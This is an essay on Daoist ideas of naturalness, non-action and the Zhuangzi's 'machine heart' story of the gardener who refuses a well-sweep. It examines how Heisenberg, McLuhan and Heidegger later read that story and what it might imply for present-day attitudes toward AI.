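# Daoist naturalness, non-action and the Zhuangzi's "machine heart" in arguments about AI

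## Naturalness, non-action and the two Daoist classics

Daoism is one of the three main currents of traditional Chinese thought, along with Confucianism and Buddhism. Its two best-known classics are the *Daodejing*, a short collection of sayings traditionally credited to a sage named Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*, a longer book of stories and dialogues. Both took shape mostly in the fourth and third centuries BCE. Writers in China and elsewhere now cite them in arguments about artificial intelligence but draw different conclusions. Some find grounds for restraint. For example, the philosopher D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, sets the humility he learned from the classics against the hope that AI will let people know, predict and control the world. Others are calmer about AI because they take from the classics that things change, that humans are one kind of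 thing among many, and that fighting the course of events does little good.

### Two books by many hands

The *Daodejing* has roughly five thousand Chinese characters in 81 chapters, most of them shorter than a page. According to tradition, its author was Laozi, an older contemporary of Confucius (551–479 BCE). But "Laozi" means "Old Master", and Eno (2010), in *Daodejing*, a translation for students, states that no such person ever lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* entry gives more credence to the traditional account of him. The two sources largely agree that several people compiled the book over a long period and that it reached something like its present form in the third century BCE.

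The wording of the *Daodejing* changed over time. In 1993 archaeologists excavated a tomb of about 300 BCE at Guodian, in Hubei province, and found bamboo slips with some 2,000 characters that match parts of the text. The standard version of chapter 19 contains the advice to cut off benevolence and discard rightness, two Confucian virtues. In the same place, the Guodian slips have "cut off artificiality, discard deceit". The older wording would appeal to someone looking for a verse against artificial intelligence, but this calls for caution because an argument based on one phrase may depend on one copyist's version of it.

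The *Zhuangzi* takes its name from Zhuang Zhou, who lived in the later fourth century BCE. About six hundred years later, the editor Guo Xiang cut a collection of 52 chapters down to the 33 that survive. He sorted them into the inner chapters (1 to 7), the outer chapters (8 to 22) and the miscellaneous chapters (23 to 33). Scholars have usually credited only the inner chapters to Zhuang Zhou, and even that remains a hypothesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* entry. The sinologist A. C. Graham traced the material to roughly four groups of writers: Zhuang Zhou's own followers, egoists who put self-preservation ahead of social convention, "primitivists" who wanted a return to simple village life, and late syncretists who tried to combine every school.

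These writers disagreed about human artifice. The primitivists set natural ways of living against conventional ones and rejected the conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inner chapters drop this contrast, because humans are social animals, and so talking, writing and paying for vegetables are also things that nature does. A modern author who quotes a primitivist passage against machines is quoting only one of the book's positions. The story of the gardener who refuses a labour-saving device comes from chapter 12, an outer chapter. The argument for the equality of things, which holds that no standpoint, including the human one, is privileged over the rest, comes from chapter 2, an inner chapter.

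Eno points out that nobody in the Warring States period (about 450–221 BCE) went by the name "Daoist," and Graham thought that Zhuang Zhou had never come across the *Daodejing*. Scholars of the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE) later grouped the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi* together. Statements about what "Daoism teaches" therefore obscure many differences between the two books.

### The way, naturalness and non-action

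*Dao* means a path or road, and by extension the right course or the teaching that sets it out. Every ancient Chinese school had its dao. Daoist writers used the word more broadly, for the course that things follow by themselves before anybody teaches them anything, which the wise person tries to go along with. Chapter 53 of the *Daodejing* keeps the image of a road, describing a great way that is level and easy to travel, though people prefer the side tracks. In the inner chapters of the *Zhuangzi*, nature provides many ways to live and no basis for preferring any of them, so the advice to "follow the way" gives less guidance than it seems to.

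*Ziran* (naturalness) joins *zi*, "self", to *ran*, "so". Something is *ziran* if it is so of itself, without anyone forcing it. The classic passage is in chapter 25 of the *Daodejing*. People model themselves on earth, earth on heaven, heaven on the way (Dao), and then, in Eno's translation, "the Dao emulates spontaneity", where "spontaneity" translates *ziran*. The last step means that the way is simply as it is, with nothing above or outside it to copy.

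The use of ziran for the natural world of forests, rivers and animals is only a little over a century old. Because modern Chinese uses the word this way, many Chinese readers take it to mean "nature" here, as English readers also tend to do. Harbsmeier (2010), in *Towards a Conceptual History of Some Concepts of Nature in Classical Chinese*, examined the early occurrences and concluded that ziran covers what humans do not intend. He notes that even in a cosmological text of the third century CE, the word does not refer to the physical world as a whole. Classical writers had other expressions for that, such as "heaven and earth" or "the myriad things".

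The mistranslation matters for machines because if ziran meant nature, a data centre would lack it simply by being manufactured, and that would settle the Daoist verdict on AI. But one of Harbsmeier's examples, from the *Huainanzi*, a second-century BCE compendium, applies ziran to the way a boat floats on water and a cart rolls on land, though carpenters make both. In another passage of the same work, the horse's mane and the ox's horns belong to heaven, while the rein in the horse's mouth and the hole through the ox's nose belong to human interference. Together, the passages suggest that the problem is forcing a creature to act against its own tendencies, and that a tool need not do this.

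Naturalness can also include human institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gods and spirits, the king and the family all have a place in it in the *Daodejing*. Ye (2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Where no outside force acts, it means that others have not made the thing so, and where no intention is at work, it means that the thing was so originally. A language model seems to fail both tests, since engineers deliberately train it on other people's words. But the boat gives some reason to think that a person's *use* of one could be natural.

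*Wuwei* (non-action) means acting without forcing things toward an end fixed in advance. In chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*, the sage "dwells in the midst of non-action" and teaches without words. The chapter also mentions achievements, for which the sage claims no credit. Eno's glossary accordingly treats *wuwei* as a manner of acting. The term's literal sense, "without doing", has misled many people into thinking that the sage does nothing.

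Interpreters differ on what manner of acting "non-action" describes. For Eno, it is action without plan or purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes desire. In its account, the rulers whom the *Daodejing* condemns for war, cruel punishment and heavy taxes go wrong because they crave wealth and power. D'Ambrosio translates the term as "not acting-for". His sage lets circumstances largely determine what to do, rather than deciding beforehand that something is good and then imposing it.

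These readings can lead to different judgments of the same project. Imagine a charity that trains a model to search for new antibiotics. The charity wants nothing for itself, so it does well on the test of desire, but it has a plan and a target, so it does badly on Eno's test. D'Ambrosio's answer would presumably depend on how tightly the charity held to its target when the work took an unexpected turn. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026), a study in human-computer interaction, reports advice from Liu Xiaogan, a scholar of the *Daodejing*, that combines several of these ideas. Liu's advice is to leave alone what runs well, to act without selfish desire when one must act, and to stay in line with the way throughout.

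Doing less is not always closer to non-action. On the desire reading, a sage drinks little because the craving has gone, while someone who forces himself to follow a rule to drink less is still striving. By the same logic, a person who swears off AI on principle may be striving as much as the person who builds it. Effortlessness is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea of a wuwei way of stealing, because the wish to steal would not arise in someone who lived naturally. An AI agent that smoothly carries out a bad task is not an example of wuwei either.

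### The heart-mind and the trigger

The gardener blames machines for *jixin*, "machine heart", a calculating state of mind. The character *xin* began as a picture of a heart, but early Chinese writers gave this organ the functions that English divides between head and heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy* lists these as thinking, understanding, knowing, intention, emotion and desire, which is why *xin* is usually translated as "heart-mind". A machine heart is therefore a condition of a whole person, including what she wants as well as how she reasons, rather than a machine's capacity for feeling.

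Both classics limit the role of the heart-mind. In the *Daodejing*, it works best when it is empty and still, because it can then respond to the way. In parts of the *Zhuangzi*, it no longer commands the rest of the body, and skilled people such as archers, wheelmakers and cicada catchers respond to the world with their whole selves. This is why craft and bodily skill come up so often in arguments about AI that start from these books.

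The first half of *jixin* ("machine heart"), *ji*, originally meant the trigger of a crossbow, according to *机*, a short history of the character (Huang and Tan, 2026). It later came to mean machines in general, and it survives in the modern words for computer (*jisuanji*, "calculating machine") and robot (*jiqiren*, "machine person"). Because so much depended on the trigger, *ji* also came to mean a crucial moment, and so an opportunity. It can also describe a quick wit. When *ji* comes after *xin* instead of before it, the word is *xinji*, an everyday and usually unflattering term for scheming.

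Zhou (2021), in *Subtle and Dangerous*, argues that ancient writers associated the trigger with danger because a tiny movement could have a large and distant result, such as a death far away. They applied the image to a careless word at court and to a small army facing a big one. Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* compares the verdicts of people who judge right and wrong to bolts shot from a crossbow. But Zhou also mentions an obscure passage in the *Zhuangzi* in which all living things come out of ji and go back into it, apparently with no hint of blame. English has no single word with this range. When a Chinese author moves from machines to scheming, the shared character makes the step feel shorter than it does in translation and may also hide a gap in the reasoning.

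### Philosophy and religion

Modern Chinese distinguishes *daojia*, the philosophical tradition of the classics, from *daojiao*, the organised religion. The religion's first lasting institution, the Way of the Celestial Masters, arose in the second century CE from what its founder took to be a new revelation by Laozi, who was by then worshipped as a god. Its followers read the *Daodejing* as scripture that promised immortality and salvation. Later Daoists pursued long life through meditation, breathing, moral precepts and alchemy, and told stories of adepts who had become immortals. Commentators read the *Daodejing*'s 81 chapters very differently. The *Xiang'er*, a religious commentary of about 200 CE, contains a programme for reaching a transcendent state. The commentary by Wang Bi, a philosopher who wrote a few decades later, has no immortals and no divine Laozi.

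Scholars disagree about how sharply to separate Daoist philosophy from Daoist religion. Zhu and colleagues report that recent scholars treat the two as inseparable, and their study combines the classics with interviews of 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners. Writers on AI borrow from both, which isn't a fault, but the two supply different premises. An argument based on the sage's few desires requires no belief in spirits. But the argument that people should make room for AI because Daoists have always lived among immortals and other strange beings depends on the religion, and it will persuade mainly those who accept that the religion belongs in the discussion.

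### From the books to AI

A harder problem for every argument of this kind, on either side, is that the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi* have "absolutely nothing to say about AI", as D’Ambrosio puts it. He concedes that any extension of them leaves some things out and distorts others. He claims only to report what he has learned from the books about looking at the world, though some other authors claim more.

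New uses of old books are common in this tradition. Du Daojian, a Daoist who died in 1318, observed that each age, including the Han, Tang and Song, had produced its own Laozi. But each new use needs its own argument. Suppose someone quotes the classics to argue that chatbots violate naturalness because people manufacture them. The quotation supports her argument only if she can explain what the ancient writers meant by ziran, and why boats and carts, which people also make, don't violate it.

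Such arguments could support three attitudes toward advanced AI. These are easier to tell apart and argue about than moods such as "restraint" and "calm", because each would have people do something different. *Caution* means slowing AI down, limiting it, or declining some uses of it, even if that requires giving something up. *Acceptance* means building AI, using it, and adjusting one's life and institutions to it. *Indifference* means making no special effort for or against AI, and tending to one's own conduct whether or not it arrives.

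A cautious person would support a proposal to pause the training of more powerful models, an accepting person would rather go ahead, and an indifferent person would not sign a petition for either side. The calm that some readers find in the *Zhuangzi* could be acceptance or indifference, which differ considerably because the accepting person actively adopts the technology. A person may also hold more than one attitude at once, for example by refusing to let a chatbot write her letters while caring little whether humans remain the most intelligent beings on earth.

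## The gardener who refused the well-sweep

Chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*, "Heaven and Earth", collects speeches and anecdotes, mostly about how a ruler or a sage should behave. One anecdote is about an old man watering vegetables. People who say that Daoists distrusted machines usually have this passage in mind, though they quote only a small part of it.

### The story

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, is returning from the southern state of Chu when he sees an old man preparing a vegetable garden near the Han river. The man has dug a passage down into a well. He walks in with a jar, fills it, and carries it out in his arms to water his plots, which is a lot of work for a small result. Zigong tells him about a device that can water a hundred plots in a day with very little effort, and asks if he would like one. The gardener looks up and asks how it works.

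Zigong describes a piece of shaped wood, heavy at the back and light at the front, which brings up water so fast that it seems to boil over. This is a well-sweep, or shadoof, a long pole that pivots on a post, with a bucket at one end and a weight at the other. Pulling the empty bucket down into the well raises the weight, which then helps to lift the full bucket. Suppose the bucket holds 20 kilograms of water and the counterweight balances 10 of them. The worker pulls down with a force equal to the weight of 10 kilograms, then lifts 10 instead of 20. The total work done on the water is the same, but half of it is now a downward pull, for which the worker can use his own body weight. He saves even more effort by staying at the top of the well, whereas the gardener, who weighs more than the water, has to climb up the passage on every trip.

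In Burton Watson's (2013) translation, *The Complete Works of Zhuangzi*, the gardener flushes with anger and then laughs. He says he heard from his teacher that "where there are machines, there are bound to be machine worries", and that where there are machine worries, there are bound to be machine hearts. A person with a machine heart, he says, has spoiled what was pure and simple in him, his spirit finds no rest, and the way no longer supports him. The gardener adds that he knows about the device but "would be ashamed to use it".

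Zigong hangs his head. When the gardener learns that his visitor is a disciple of Confucius, he becomes ruder still. He says such people pile up learning to make themselves look like sages, and sing sad songs to win a reputation. He tells Zigong that someone who cannot even look after his own body has no time to look after the world, and that he should go away and let him work.

### From machine to machine heart

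The gardener argues that machines lead to machine affairs, which lead to a machine heart, then to a loss of purity, an unsettled spirit, and finally a person whom the way does not support. The word *bi*, "must" or "surely", occurs only in the steps up to the machine heart. In the Chinese text printed with James Legge's translation in *The Texts of Taoism* (1891), the gardener's quotation of his teacher also ends there, which makes the rest the gardener's own addition. Ancient manuscripts had no quotation marks, so an editor decided where the quotation ends.

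Translators disagree about the meaning of *jishi*, "machine affairs", which machines are supposed to bring with them. Watson has "machine worries", while Legge has "subtle doings". Krajewska (2012), in *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi*, uses Kristofer Schipper's version, "the problems of machines". If machine affairs are the business that comes with owning a device, the claim that machines must bring them is close to true by definition, since somebody has to set up the post, replace the rope and decide whose plots get water first. But if they are cunning undertakings, as Legge's wording suggests, the teacher is making a factual claim about how people behave, and it has plenty of exceptions.

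The argument depends mostly on the step from machine affairs to the machine heart. Lu Jun (2025), in *Dominating Things Without Being Dominated by Objects*, takes this step as a causal claim. In his account, tools lead to technical ways of acting, which gradually shape how people think and what they value. This is believable, since Zigong recommends the sweep by comparing effort with results, and a gardener who gets used to judging irrigation this way might begin to judge his friends the same way. Psychologists have started to test whether AI has comparable effects on its users. But a tendency is much weaker than a "must", because a villager who grew up with a well-sweep might use it as absent-mindedly as the old man uses his jar.

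The teacher's argument also risks using "affairs" in two senses. Every machine brings affairs such as upkeep, but upkeep doesn't obviously make anyone a schemer. Cunning undertakings might well do so, but not every machine brings those. The teacher can get from the machine to the machine heart only if "affairs" means the same thing in both halves of his saying.

The saying might instead be about character. The Chinese phrase that Watson renders "where there are machines" can also mean "one who has machines". Hashimoto (2000), in *Changes in the Interpretation of the "Old Man of Hanyin" Story*, a Japanese article, paraphrases it roughly as saying that anyone who relies on ingenious tools has a scheming heart. Relying on them would then be a sign of a scheming heart that may have been there all along. This reading fits Zigong, who already prizes large results from little effort, though nothing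 in the story suggests that he has ever watered a garden. It also fits the gardener's shame, since people are ashamed of what an act shows about them, while a forecast of harm would more naturally make them afraid. The drawback is that refusing the sweep would then cure nobody, because a calculating man would still be calculating without it.

The claim that a machine heart spoils purity is true more or less by definition. The gardener's term for purity is *chunbai*, literally "pure white", and a heart with scheming in it isn't pure. The claim therefore adds nothing further about machines. It also sets a severe standard, because the gardener says the purity is not *complete*, so even a little scheming would spoil it.

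The gardener's remark about the unsettled spirit is another causal claim, this time about what happens inside one person. Krajewska points out that the *Yellow Emperor's Classic of Internal Medicine*, the most important early text of Chinese medicine, places the spirit in the heart, so an ancient reader could have taken the disturbance literally. Hashimoto finds related ideas in the inner chapters. In chapter 7, cleverness and skill exhaust the body and distress the heart. In chapter 6, life is settled for people who have no "affairs", and the Chinese words for "affairs" and "settled" are the same ones the gardener uses. Chapter 4 says that people who compete by skill begin openly and end in underhand tricks, but the adverb there, *chang*, can mean "usually" as well as "always". The gardener's claim would also be more plausible with "usually", since many schemers seem untroubled.

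His last step is that the way does not carry a person with an unsettled spirit. He puts this in the grammatical form that classical writers used to state what something is, so it looks like doctrine rather than an observation. But it is hard to reconcile with a speech near the beginning of the same chapter, in which the way covers and carries all things, with the same verb, *zai*, for "carry". All things would include the owners of well-sweeps. The gardener presumably means that such people lose the ease of someone who goes along with the way, not that they are outside it.

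Three of these steps are, or can be, causal: from machines to cunning affairs, from cunning affairs to a scheming heart, and from lost purity to an unsettled spirit. If each step held for eight in ten of the people who reached it, about half of those who own machines would end up unsettled (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That would be a good reason to be careful with machines, but it wouldn't justify the gardener's certainty.

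### Zigong's conversion and Confucius's verdict

People who use the story today often stop at the gardener's shame. Lu Jun, for example, quotes the speech up to that point and leaves out the ending.

Zigong is so shaken that he walks thirty *li*, roughly 12 kilometres, before he recovers. When his disciples ask what happened, he says he used to think there was only one real man in the world, and that he had learned from Confucius that the sage's way is to achieve a lot with little effort. Now he believes that the sage holds fast to the way, which makes his virtue complete, then his body and then his spirit. Profit and machines have no place in such a man's heart, and neither praise nor blame from the whole world affects him. Zigong calls himself a man of the wind-blown waves by comparison. His account of the gardener is hard to reconcile with the way the gardener has just lost his temper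 at Zigong's advice.

Back in the state of Lu, Zigong reports all this to Confucius, who seems less impressed. Confucius says the man practises the arts of Hundun, and that he knows one thing but not the second and orders the inner but not the outer. Hundun, whose name means something like primal chaos, is an emperor in chapter 7 of the *Zhuangzi* who has no openings for seeing, hearing, eating or breathing. Two other emperors wanted to repay his kindness, so they bored one hole in him each day, and on the seventh day he died. Confucius goes on to describe someone who returns to simplicity through non-action, holds on to his nature and spirit, and wanders through the common world. He asks whether such a person would astonish Zigong, and how the two of them could hope to understand the arts of Hundun.

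Commentators have argued for centuries about whether this is praise. One difficulty is the character *jia*, which stands before the word for "practise". It can mean "false", which is how Watson ("bogus practitioners") and Legge ("makes a pretence") take it. But *jia* can also mean "borrow", in which case the gardener would be cultivating himself by means of Hundun's arts, and the phrase would contain no criticism. Hashimoto prefers this reading and cites three other places in the *Zhuangzi* where *jia* means making use of something. The closest is in chapter 21, where someone borrows perfect words to cultivate the heart, with the same verb for "cultivate" as in Confucius's remark. Lin Xiyi, a Song dynasty commentator, understood *jia* as "great", which would make the gardener a great practitioner.

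Zigong's astonishment is another difficulty, and Hashimoto sorts the interpretations by how they explain it. Some critics of the gardener hold that a true follower of Hundun would have blended in so well that Zigong would have noticed nothing. Others hold that a true follower would have astonished him even more. The gardener's admirers think he was a true follower, and most of them therefore find Zigong's astonishment natural, though a few think Confucius is telling Zigong that he had no need to be astonished.

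The critical interpretation goes back to the editor Guo Xiang. He wrote in his commentary that the gardener is no true follower of Hundun, because he is attached to old methods and ashamed to join in the world's business. A true follower moves with the world without losing himself. Most later commentators agreed. Hashimoto thinks Guo Xiang changed the story's meaning to make Zhuangzi seem adaptable, because educated people of Guo Xiang's time complained that Zhuangzi's ideas were empty talk and useless in changing circumstances.

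Hashimoto's best evidence is from the *Huainanzi*, a second-century BCE compendium some four centuries older than Guo Xiang's commentary. It uses almost the same words, plainly as praise, to describe the "true person", who keeps to the one and does not know the second, and orders the inner while taking no notice of the outer. Other chapters of the *Zhuangzi* also recommend guarding the inner and keeping to "the one". Hashimoto concludes that Confucius praises the gardener from beginning to end.

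The *Huainanzi* is weaker evidence than it seems. Its compilers left out the clause containing *jia*, and their true person wanders at the edges of heaven and earth, not through the common world. Critics of the gardener rely mostly on the *Zhuangzi*'s wording in these two places, so the compilers may have turned a criticism into praise. Hashimoto replies that the gardener already lives in the common world, as a farmer among ordinary people, and Zigong does describe him that way. But in the scene he works alone and drives away his only visitor.

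Other evidence also counts against the gardener. In Chinese, saying that someone knows one thing but not the second is normally a reproach. Chapter 19 of the *Zhuangzi* has a cautionary tale about a hermit, Shan Bao, who looked after his inner life so well that at seventy he still had the complexion of a child, but he neglected the outer, and a hungry tiger ate him. Confucius's complaint that the gardener "orders the inner but not the outer" sounds similar. Hashimoto may be right about *jia*, which can't settle the matter alone, but on balance the critical interpretation seems somewhat more likely.

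The dispute affects what the story implies about machines. If Confucius is criticising the gardener, he believes that someone can live in the ordinary world, presumably with its well-sweeps, and still have a simple heart, so the "must" in the gardener's argument is false. Watson comes close to this reading in a note, where he explains that the true man of the way does not reject society "and its inventions". Watson added the inventions himself, as Confucius never mentions the sweep. If Confucius is praising the gardener, nobody in the story contradicts the "must". Confucius is also not always a reliable guide in the *Zhuangzi*. Earlier in chapter 12, Laozi lectures him on things he could never have found out for himself.

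### Rejecting the machine or rejecting the motive

Villaver and Mandane (2023), in *The Zhuangist Primitivist Attitude Towards Technology*, take the gardener's refusal at face value and connect it with the chapters that Graham attributed to a "primitivist" writer. In their view, the sweep counts as technology because Zigong offers it to maximize gain, and the gardener's refusal is a real choice because he knows what he is turning down. They conclude that the primitivist opposed technology, much like modern people who fear that it alienates them from themselves.

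Villaver and Mandane take part of their evidence from chapter 9, in which the celebrated horse trainer Bo Le leaves more than half of his horses dead. The chapter's author groups him with the potter and the carpenter, who force clay and wood into unnatural shapes. Villaver and Mandane infer that machines have no place in the primitivist's unspoiled world. They also note that the gardener sneers at Zigong's learning, just as the author of chapter 10 condemns rulers for their fondness for knowledge.

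These parallels show that the gardener and the primitivist have similar outlooks. They show less about machines, because the main targets in the primitivist chapters are Confucian morality, ritual, music and learning. Villaver and Mandane themselves report Graham's view that the criticism there does not centre on "practically useful devices". Chapter 10 has a stronger passage, which Hashimoto quotes for a different purpose. Its author wants to destroy the plumb line, throw away the compass and the square, and break the fingers of a master craftsman named Chui. Only then, he thinks, will people have skill of their own. This is certainly an attack on tools, but its author is worried about what an expert's brilliance does to everyone else's abilities, while the gardener is worried about his own spirit.

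Other interpreters think the gardener is really objecting to a motive or a state of mind. Lu Jun thinks Zhuangzi is not fundamentally opposed to technology and criticises only machine affairs and the machine heart. Krajewska reports that Graham read the objection to the sweep as a metaphor for a person's spiritual disposition. She agrees that the trouble starts in the heart, but believes the story's author was also worried about actual machines. She also compares the story with Heidegger's philosophy of technology. Hashimoto reads the gardener's primitive farming as a symbol of rejecting cleverness in general.

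There is a good deal to be said for this view. The gardener describes only damage inside the person who uses the well-sweep. He doesn't dispute that it would water a hundred plots a day, or claim that it would hurt the soil or empty the well. The opening of chapter 12 also has its own chain, which links skill to affairs, affairs to rightness, rightness to virtue, and virtue to the way. Its author thought that skilled work could be part of a good order. Watson suspects that the author was trying to reconcile Daoist and Confucian ideals of government, so the author may not have shared the gardener's views at all.

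Even so, the gardener refuses the sweep itself. If only his motive mattered, he could accept the device and keep an eye on his heart. He doesn't consider this, because his teacher has told him that a machine heart is bound to follow from using machines. Lu Jun writes that tools necessarily lead to machine affairs, which then shape the heart, but also that Zhuangzi objects only to the affairs and the heart. If the connection is necessary, nobody can have the tool without the things Zhuangzi objects to. Lu Jun's remedy is self-cultivation, on the model of Cook Ding, the butcher in chapter 3 whose skill goes beyond technique. But anyone who used machines with a quiet heart would be a counterexample to the teacher's claim.

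The gardener rejects the machine because of what he expects it to do to his heart. A modern reader can share that concern and still use the machine, but only by giving up his claim that using machines must lead to a machine heart. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether its doctors may use a language model to draft letters to patients. Someone who agreed with the gardener would say no whatever the doctors had in mind, while someone who cared only about the motive would want to know whether the doctors planned to spend the time they saved with their patients or to push more patients through the clinic.

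### The jar and the tunnel

An obvious objection to the gardener is that he uses technology himself. His jar is the work of a potter, one of the craftsmen blamed in chapter 9 for doing violence to their materials, and his passage into the well is a small work of engineering. The Chinese wording strengthens the objection. The verb for digging the passage is *zao*, "to bore" or "to chisel", which Zigong also uses for cutting the wood of the well-sweep. The same verb describes what the two emperors did to Hundun, whom the gardener follows.

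If the objection succeeds, the gardener has to give up either his argument or his jar. He could answer it by distinguishing tools from machines. A jar does nothing unless he carries it, and he gets about as much out of it as he puts in, whereas the sweep's counterweight does part of the lifting. This distinction fits the origin of *ji* as the word for a crossbow trigger, where a slight movement has a large effect. It also fits Zigong's praise of the sweep for achieving a lot with little effort. Someone who works with such a device every day has a constant reason to look for ways to get even more from less effort, while someone carrying a jar has less reason to.

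This is probably the best reply, but the tunnel undermines it. The gardener dug it to make every later trip easier, so he did extra work once to save more work later. That is the kind of calculation he accuses machine users of. If he answers that he dug it years ago and no longer thinks about it, a family that had owned a well-sweep for two generations could say the same, and his complaint would then apply only to new devices. Guo Xiang accused him of more or less this when he wrote that the old man had turned his back on the present.

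The gardener could argue instead that his jar and tunnel encourage a little calculation and the sweep encourages a lot more. A chatbot turns one typed sentence into several pages, so by this measure it would encourage far more calculation than the sweep and give him more reason to worry. This argument is more reasonable than his original one, and it would let him refuse some devices while keeping others. But he could no longer tell Zigong that a machine heart must follow from a machine. He would have to explain how much calculation a person can live with, and why a well-sweep is already too much.

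## How the story became a criticism of modern technology

For centuries, commentators on the gardener's story argued mostly about whether Confucius was praising him. In the twentieth century, Western writers who knew the passage only in translation began to quote it as an early warning about industrial machinery, and a physicist did much to make it famous.

### Heisenberg, McLuhan and the heart like a machine

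In November 1953 Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, lectured in Munich on how physics had changed the modern picture of nature. The lecture was part of a series on the arts in the technological age, and became the first chapter of his book *Das Naturbild der heutigen Physik* (1955). Heisenberg mentions a common complaint that technology has transformed people's surroundings and thereby dangerously transformed their thinking, causing the crises of the age, which also show in modern art. He replies that the complaint is much older than modern technology, and quotes the gardener story as evidence. His quotation ends with the gardener saying he would be ashamed to use the device, and leaves out Zigong's conversion and Confucius's verdict.

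Heisenberg used Richard Wilhelm's German translation of 1912, which changes the argument. In Wilhelm's version, a person who uses machines does all his business *maschinenmäßig*, "in a machine-like way", and so gets a *Maschinenherz*, a machine heart. Others have found upkeep or cunning in "machine affairs", but Wilhelm's wording suggests neither. A machine-like heart also differs from a scheming one, since a schemer adapts to every opportunity while a machine repeats itself. Wilhelm's gardener seems to be worried about something like the assembly line. The step from acting mechanically to having a machine heart is easier to accept than in the original, because someone who does everything mechanically could easily become mechanical inside. But the first step, from using machines to doing everything mechanically, is harder to believe, since a man can use a well-sweep without acting mechanically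 in the rest of his life.

Heisenberg thought the story contained a good deal of truth. He thought the phrase "uncertainty in the stirrings of the spirit", Wilhelm's version of the unsettled spirit, might be one of the best descriptions of people in the crisis of his own time. But he didn't accept the gardener's conclusion. He argued that machines had spread far beyond anything the Chinese sage could have imagined, yet people had still made the most beautiful works of art, and simplicity of soul had never entirely disappeared. Humanity had also risen by developing tools, he argued, so technology itself could not be the cause of the trouble. He put more of the blame on how fast technology had spread in the previous fifty years, which had left people no time to adjust, though he doubted that even this was a complete explanation.

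This is a good objection to the gardener's "must", because people had machines for two thousand years and kept some simplicity. It also implies that, if speed does the damage, slowing a device's spread so that people have time to adjust matters more than refusing it. Yet Heisenberg was unsure how much control people had. Earlier in the chapter he compares the growth of technology to a biological process and suggests that people may one day be as inseparable from their devices as a snail is from its shell.

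The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan took the story from Heisenberg and used it twice. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), reprinted in *Essential McLuhan*, he cites page 20 of the English translation of Heisenberg's book and quotes the passage with Heisenberg's introduction to it. The English goes a little further than the German, since the machine user now "grows a heart like a machine". McLuhan presents the gardener as a member of a "tradition-directed" society and his outlook as the wisdom of a "pre-literate" world. This description is odd because the story comes from a literary classic and the gardener mocks a disciple of Confucius for his learning.

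McLuhan quotes the passage again in *Understanding Media* (1964), where he writes that Heisenberg cites the Chinese sage "with approval" and suggests that people would do well to stand aside from most new technical forms. Heisenberg did approve of the gardener's description of a troubled mind, but he went on to deny that technology itself was to blame. McLuhan leaves this denial out of his summary, so readers who know the story only from *Understanding Media* could easily think that Heisenberg endorsed the gardener's refusal.

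### Heidegger and the usefulness of the useless

The philosopher Martin Heidegger gave his lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" in the same Munich series on 18 November 1953, according to Monoskop's page *Martin Heidegger*. The lecture became a standard text in the philosophy of technology. It doesn't mention the *Zhuangzi*, although Heidegger had known the book for decades. In 1930 he tried to explain a lecture on truth with the story in which Zhuangzi, standing above the river Hao, claims to know that the fish are happy. Parkes (1987), in *Thoughts on the Way*, reports that a listener named Petzet said the story conveyed Heidegger's point to the audience better than the lecture had.

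Heidegger later became more interested in what the *Zhuangzi* calls the usefulness of the useless. *The Contemporary Relevance of Non-usefulness and the Mechanical Heart* (Zhong Zhenyu, 2017) connects this interest with Heidegger's life. He had supported the Nazis and served as a university rector under them. In 1944 his university sorted its professors by usefulness and put him at the top of the useless group, and he ended up digging trenches by the Rhine. In March 1945 he wrote to his wife that he had learned the nature of "the unnecessary" from a short conversation between two Chinese thinkers. He equated "the unnecessary" with Being, the central subject of his philosophy.

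Zhong identifies the conversation as one from chapter 26. The logician Huizi tells Zhuangzi that his words are useless. Zhuangzi answers that the earth is vast, but a person standing on it uses only the patch under his feet. He asks whether that patch would still be useful if someone dug away all the rest, down to the underworld. Huizi admits that it wouldn't, and Zhuangzi says that the usefulness of the useless is now clear. On 8 May 1945, the day of Germany's defeat, Heidegger finished a fictional dialogue that ends with this exchange. In the dialogue he hoped the Germans would become a useless people who waited, and he saw both the winners and the losers of the war as products of modern technology. Zhong takes this as serious self-examination, but also says that Heidegger, who had been a university rector under the Nazis, was trying to clear himself.

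Zhuangzi's example shows that useful things depend on things nobody is using. But an engineer could still include those unused things in a calculation, by calling the surrounding ground a safety margin and budgeting for it. In a late lecture at a vocational school, Heidegger quoted a stronger example from chapter 1 of the *Zhuangzi*. Huizi complains that a huge tree is too gnarled for any carpenter to use. Zhuangzi suggests planting it in open country, where no axe will ever cut it short, and lying down beneath it. Heidegger concluded that it is a mistake to measure the useless by the standard of usefulness. A forester who kept the tree as a timber reserve would still be making that mistake.

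### Enframing and the machine heart

Enframing (*Gestell*) is Heidegger's name for the way of seeing, characteristic of modern technology, in which everything, including people, appears as stock to be ordered, stored and used. A river is seen as a supply of power and a worker as a human resource. Heidegger and the gardener both accept that machines work, but worry about what happens to people who think only in terms of results. Both believe that such people lose touch with something larger, which the gardener calls the way and Heidegger calls Being.

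But the gardener and Heidegger disagree about whether the machines or the way of thinking comes first. The gardener thinks using a machine leads to a machine heart, while Heidegger thinks enframing comes before the machines and makes them possible. He sees even the atom bomb as only one of its signs. On his view, a person who gave up every device could still see the world as stock. The gardener is also concerned with one man's spirit, while Heidegger is describing a whole era, which he doesn't think human action alone can end. *Technological Paradigm in Ancient Taoism* (Teschner and Tomasi, 2009) explains his alternative, *Gelassenheit* or "releasement", as letting devices into daily life while refusing to treat them as absolute. This leaves room for using technology, which the gardener rejects.

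Heidegger might not have objected to the well-sweep that the gardener famously refuses to use. He thought older crafts drew out what was already in nature, and Zhong gives the relation between a waterwheel and its river as an example. The well-sweep, a wooden lever that lifts water with a counterweight, seems closer to the waterwheel than to a power station.

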